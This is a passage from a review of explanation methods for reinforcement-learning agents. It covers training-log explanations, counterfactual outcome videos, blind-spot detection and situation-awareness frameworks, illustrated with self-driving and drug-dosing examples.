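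*D'BEAST* (Irfan, Khatim and Arief, 2026) looks for the reason in the agent's training instead. The agent drives in a simulator and keeps its Q-values in a table. The researchers log every update to the table and mark those that involved a "bad experience", such as a collision, leaving the road or failing to yield to a pedestrian. To explain a choice, the program searches for the smallest group of bad experiences that accounts for it. It tests a group by removing it from the log, replaying the rest of the training from the same starting table, and checking whether the agent chooses differently.

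In one example, the agent braked and steered left instead of accelerating straight ahead. The explanation is that in training episode 435, accelerating straight ahead in that state had taken the car off the road. This lowered the action's Q-value from 41.65 to 32.53. The program also tested whether the experience or its penalty was responsible:

| What the program replayed | Advantage of braking and steering left |
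|---|---|
| All the training | 6.14 |
| The experience without its penalty | 0.48 |
| Everything except the experience | −1.49 |

The car therefore steers left only because of this experience, and most of the effect comes from the penalty.

Irfan and colleagues first checked that bad experiences mattered. On the full route, the trained agent reached its goal from 33 of 40 starting positions. When they removed the bad experiences, or only their penalties, from the last 1,200 training episodes, the resulting agents never reached the goal. They then examined 47 decisions made shortly before one of these altered agents failed. In 46 of them, removing a small group of bad experiences or their penalties made the trained agent choose the same action as the failed agent. A single experience was enough in 25 cases.

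Some of these explanations may be fragile. Many of the agent's choices on the full route were almost ties, so a small change to the training could have reversed them. Removing ordinary experiences also changed the choice in 6 of the 26 testable cases. The exact replay works only for agents that store their Q-values in a table, which rules out most modern driving systems. It also doesn't show what would have happened if the agent had retrained from scratch and explored differently.

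A driver cannot use the information that episode 435 went badly, and Irfan and colleagues did not test their explanations on users. They intend them for developers, who can check whether the agent learned something sensible from the event. Doctors might find this kind of explanation more useful, because the experiences behind a recommended dose could come from past patients, whom they could compare with their own.

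### Showing what would happen next

In most of the experiments with doctors, the explanation did not show what the AI expected to happen if the doctor used her own dose instead. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, designed a method for questions of this kind. Their example is an agent that crosses a grid containing a forest, traps and a monster. A user asks why it goes up and then right, instead of right until it reaches a wall and then up. The program answers in four steps:

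1. It adds a bonus to the Q-values of the actions the user suggested, so that the agent prefers them. The bonus fades as the agent moves away from its current state, and the agent gradually returns to its own policy.
2. It simulates the agent's original plan and the user's alternative for the same number of steps.
3. It translates both simulations into terms the user understands, such as "in the forest" or "next to the monster".
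4. It reports the consequences that occur under one plan but not the other.

The doctor could use the same method to ask what would happen if her patient took a medium dose all week. She could then weigh a faster fall in blood pressure against a higher risk of fainting, and might reasonably decide differently from the agent if a nurse will be watching the patient.

The evidence for this method is thin. In a pilot study, 82 people chose between example explanations and tended to favour ones that contained plenty of information and covered the agent's strategy instead of a single action. The study measured people's preferences but did not test their understanding. The grid was also so simple that the reason for a single step may have been too obvious to need explaining.

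Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, present COViz, a program that shows on video what would happen if a simulated car took its second-best action once and then drove normally for a few more steps. The alternative car appears as a red outline moving away from the original. To make a summary, COViz picks the situations where the agent assigns the most different values to the states in which the two cars end up.

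In two studies, with 115 and 49 participants after exclusions, people watched four situations for each of three agents and judged which rewards mattered more to each agent. Each person saw one kind of explanation in the first study and three kinds in the second.

| What participants saw | Correct, first study | Correct, second study |
|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 31% | not tested |
| Video of the alternative | 42% | 40% |
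| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| Video and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

Combining the bars with the video was significantly better than anything else in both studies, plausibly because the bars show what the agent expects to gain from an action and the video shows what that means on the road. However, in the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the video alone first. One called the combination "too confusing".

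COViz changes only one action, and the car can often undo it at once. When Amitai and colleagues chose situations by the gap between Q-values, the two cars' paths were almost identical. Similarly, one drug dose that is slightly too high might make little difference after a week, but a month of such doses could harm the patient. The method of van der Waa and colleagues is better suited to showing the effect of repeated doses because it can follow an alternative for longer. It also starts from the user's own idea, while COViz normally uses the agent's second choice, which may not be what the doctor had in mind.

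Both methods depend on a simulation. If the simulation leaves out a second drug the patient takes, it will predict the wrong outcome for both the agent's dose and the doctor's.

### Warning where it fails and how likely that is

A simulator for training self-driving cars may contain no ambulances. When an agent trained in it meets a real ambulance, it will confidently keep driving instead of pulling over, because the road looks the same to it with or without one. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) uses this example to introduce *blind spots*, states in which an agent makes unexpected errors because its training differed from the real world. The paper focuses on errors that arise because the agent lacks information. Several real situations can then look like the same state to the agent, and that state is a blind spot if the agent's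 action would be unacceptable in at least one of them.

More training in the same simulator can't solve this problem. Ramakrishnan and colleagues therefore train a separate model to predict where the blind spots are:

1. An expert who can see the whole situation corrects the agent as it acts, or demonstrates the task.
2. A program records whether the agent's action was acceptable in each state. The records from demonstrations are less certain, because the agent's action may differ from the expert's and still be fine.
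3. A statistical method estimates how reliable the records are and combines them.
4. The program learns to predict blind spots in states the expert never reviewed, using things the agent can observe. For example, the agent may not recognise an ambulance but may register a large vehicle of an unusual colour.
5. The agent asks for help when the predicted probability of a blind spot is high enough.

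One unacceptable action is enough to show that a state is a blind spot, but a state can still be one even if every action observed there was acceptable. Suppose the dosing agent has no record of patients' other drugs, and 1 in 20 of the patients it can't distinguish takes a drug that makes its dose dangerous. A doctor who reviews 20 of these patients has a 36% chance of seeing none of the dangerous cases.

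In tests on two simulated games, with a program standing in for the expert, the method predicted blind spots better than simpler approaches and helped the agent decide when to ask for help. The method assumes that blind spots correlate with something the agent can observe. If patients who take the second drug look like everyone else in the agent's data, the model can only flag every patient or none.

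*A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors* (2021) describes a program that infers an agent's blind spots from its behaviour alone. In one test with a simulated agent that could not tell red from green, the program inferred both what the agent could not see and which colour it was probably assuming. When the agent often acted at random, a version of the program that did not account for this inferred blind spots that the agent did not have.

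Ramakrishnan's method also gives one measure of how sure an agent is, the predicted probability of a blind spot. A hospital can base a rule on this probability. If a dangerous dose is 50 times as bad as interrupting a doctor unnecessarily, the agent should ask the doctor whenever the probability of danger is above 2%. Q-values can't show how sure an agent is, because a high Q-value means that the agent expects a good result, and the car in the example expects one as it drives on past the ambulance.

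This rule works only if the probabilities are *calibrated*, meaning that about 2 in every 100 cases rated at 2% are dangerous. Because blind spots are rare, the researchers trained the program on extra copies of the known examples. This made blind spots look more common than they are, so the researchers then had to correct the probabilities.

### Is behaviour enough, or do users need reasons?

Lage and colleagues call their policy summaries a "non-causal" description of an agent's behaviour and contrast them with explanations in Miller's sense, which give causes in answer to "why" questions. If Miller is right about what people want, a summary leaves out the most important part, the causes, although users may not need them even if they would naturally ask for them.

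The evidence is mixed. A video of the agent's behaviour was the best guide to its goal in the experiment by Towers and colleagues, and almost nobody in Lage's HIV task reasoned from the purpose of a treatment. But people in Madumal's experiment predicted the StarCraft agent better when they heard causal explanations as well as watching it play. These results do not settle the matter, partly because Madumal's participants knew the game, while Lage's knew nothing about the disguised drugs.

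The value of reasons depends on what the user has to do. A clinic deciding whether to let the agent treat patients with weak kidneys can rely on good test results. Reasons matter more when a case differs from all the examples, such as a young patient with weak kidneys when almost all the others were old. They also matter when a patient contests a refusal. In either situation, a false reason could do more harm than no reason.

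A decision can also have several kinds of cause at once. The dosing agent gave a low dose because the patient's kidneys are weak, because its reward function penalises low blood pressure heavily, and perhaps because a higher dose went badly in training. The doctor needs the first cause to check the patient's records, the hospital needs the second to judge the agent's priorities, and the developer needs the third to fix a fault. This fits Miller's claim that explanations are selective, but choosing the right cause requires knowing who is asking.

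### How much to say, and when

According to Merhout and Inclezan, a good explanation should follow the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for conversation: say what is true, say enough but no more, keep to what is relevant and be clear. It is hard to say enough but no more because the amount of information people prefer is a poor guide to the amount that helps them.

In Merhout and Inclezan's small survey, eight of the 12 participants thought the explanation of Zelda's day off gave the right amount of information, and three wanted more. Five wanted more from a second explanation, which ended with a note that other rotas might break different rules. Participants in van der Waa's pilot also favoured plenty of information. Yet extra detail did not significantly improve people's predictions of the StarCraft agent's behaviour, and Amitai's participants disliked the combination that helped them most.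 Developers therefore have to measure how well people do with each version of an explanation. They could also start with a short answer and let people ask for more, as Amitai and colleagues suggest.

The best time for an explanation also depends on its content. Passengers trusted a simulated car more when it gave explanations before it acted, but a warning about a blind spot is most useful before the journey begins. A doctor needs the reason for an unusual dose while deciding whether to approve it, and an investigator needs the training log only after something has gone wrong.

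### Working backwards from the user's task

*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI)* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) proposes choosing the content of an explanation based on what the user needs to know. It draws on research into *situation awareness*, which has three levels: perceiving what is around you, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. For the user of an AI agent, these correspond roughly to knowing what the agent did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances.

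An explanation can support one level without supporting the others. In the first Minecraft experiment by Paleja and colleagues, the short phrase supported understanding but not projection, while the decision tree supported both. *Incorporating Explanations into Human-Machine Interfaces for Trust and Situation Awareness* (2024) applies the levels to people inside and outside self-driving cars. It suggests that explaining the car's chosen action covers only the first two levels, and that people may also need to know how it will react to future conditions.

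Two invented cases show how the framework leads to different explanations. In the first, an ambulance comes up behind a driver who is supervising a Level 2 car whose training included no emergency vehicles. In the second, a doctor has to approve the low dose that a dosing agent recommends for a patient with high blood pressure and weak kidneys.

| | Driver supervising the car | Doctor approving the dose |
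|---|---|---|
| Decision | Whether to take over, within seconds | Whether to change the dose, within minutes |
| Perceive | Whether the car has detected the ambulance | The dose, the readings behind it, the date of the kidney test and any missing information |
| Understand | If the car has not detected the ambulance, it will not give way | Why the agent prefers a low dose to the medium one she would have given |
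| Project | Whether the car will pull over or keep going | How the patient's pressure is likely to change this week on either dose |

The driver has almost no time to understand anything new on the road, so she has to learn about the blind spot before she sets off. While driving, she then needs only a simple sign of what the car has detected. Reward bars or a choice of alternative outcomes would distract her. Once she knows whether the car has detected the ambulance, projection (predicting what will happen next) is fairly easy.

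The doctor has time to read a reason and compare two outcomes, and she needs both because she can't see the effects of a dose by looking at the patient. For her, the most dangerous gap is at the first level, because if the agent used an old kidney test, its reason and forecast may both be convincing and wrong. The date of the test should therefore be easy to see, even if this leaves less room for the reason.

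Other people involved in the same cases need different information. The ambulance crew, who can't read the car's dashboard, need to know that it may not move out of the way. The patient doesn't have to judge the dose, but she should know which of her records the agent used, so that she can correct them, and which symptoms mean she should call a doctor. A regulator makes decisions about thousands of cars or patients at once, so an explanation of one dose would hardly help it. It needs error rates for different groups, a list of known weaknesses and evidence that updates have fixed them. After an accident, it might also want a training history like the one D'BEAST provides.

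One explanation can't serve the driver, the patient and the regulator equally well, but much of what they need could come from the same tests. If testing shows that a dosing agent fails when patients take a second drug, the regulator can require a fix, the doctor can check those patients herself, and patients can tell their doctor what else they take.
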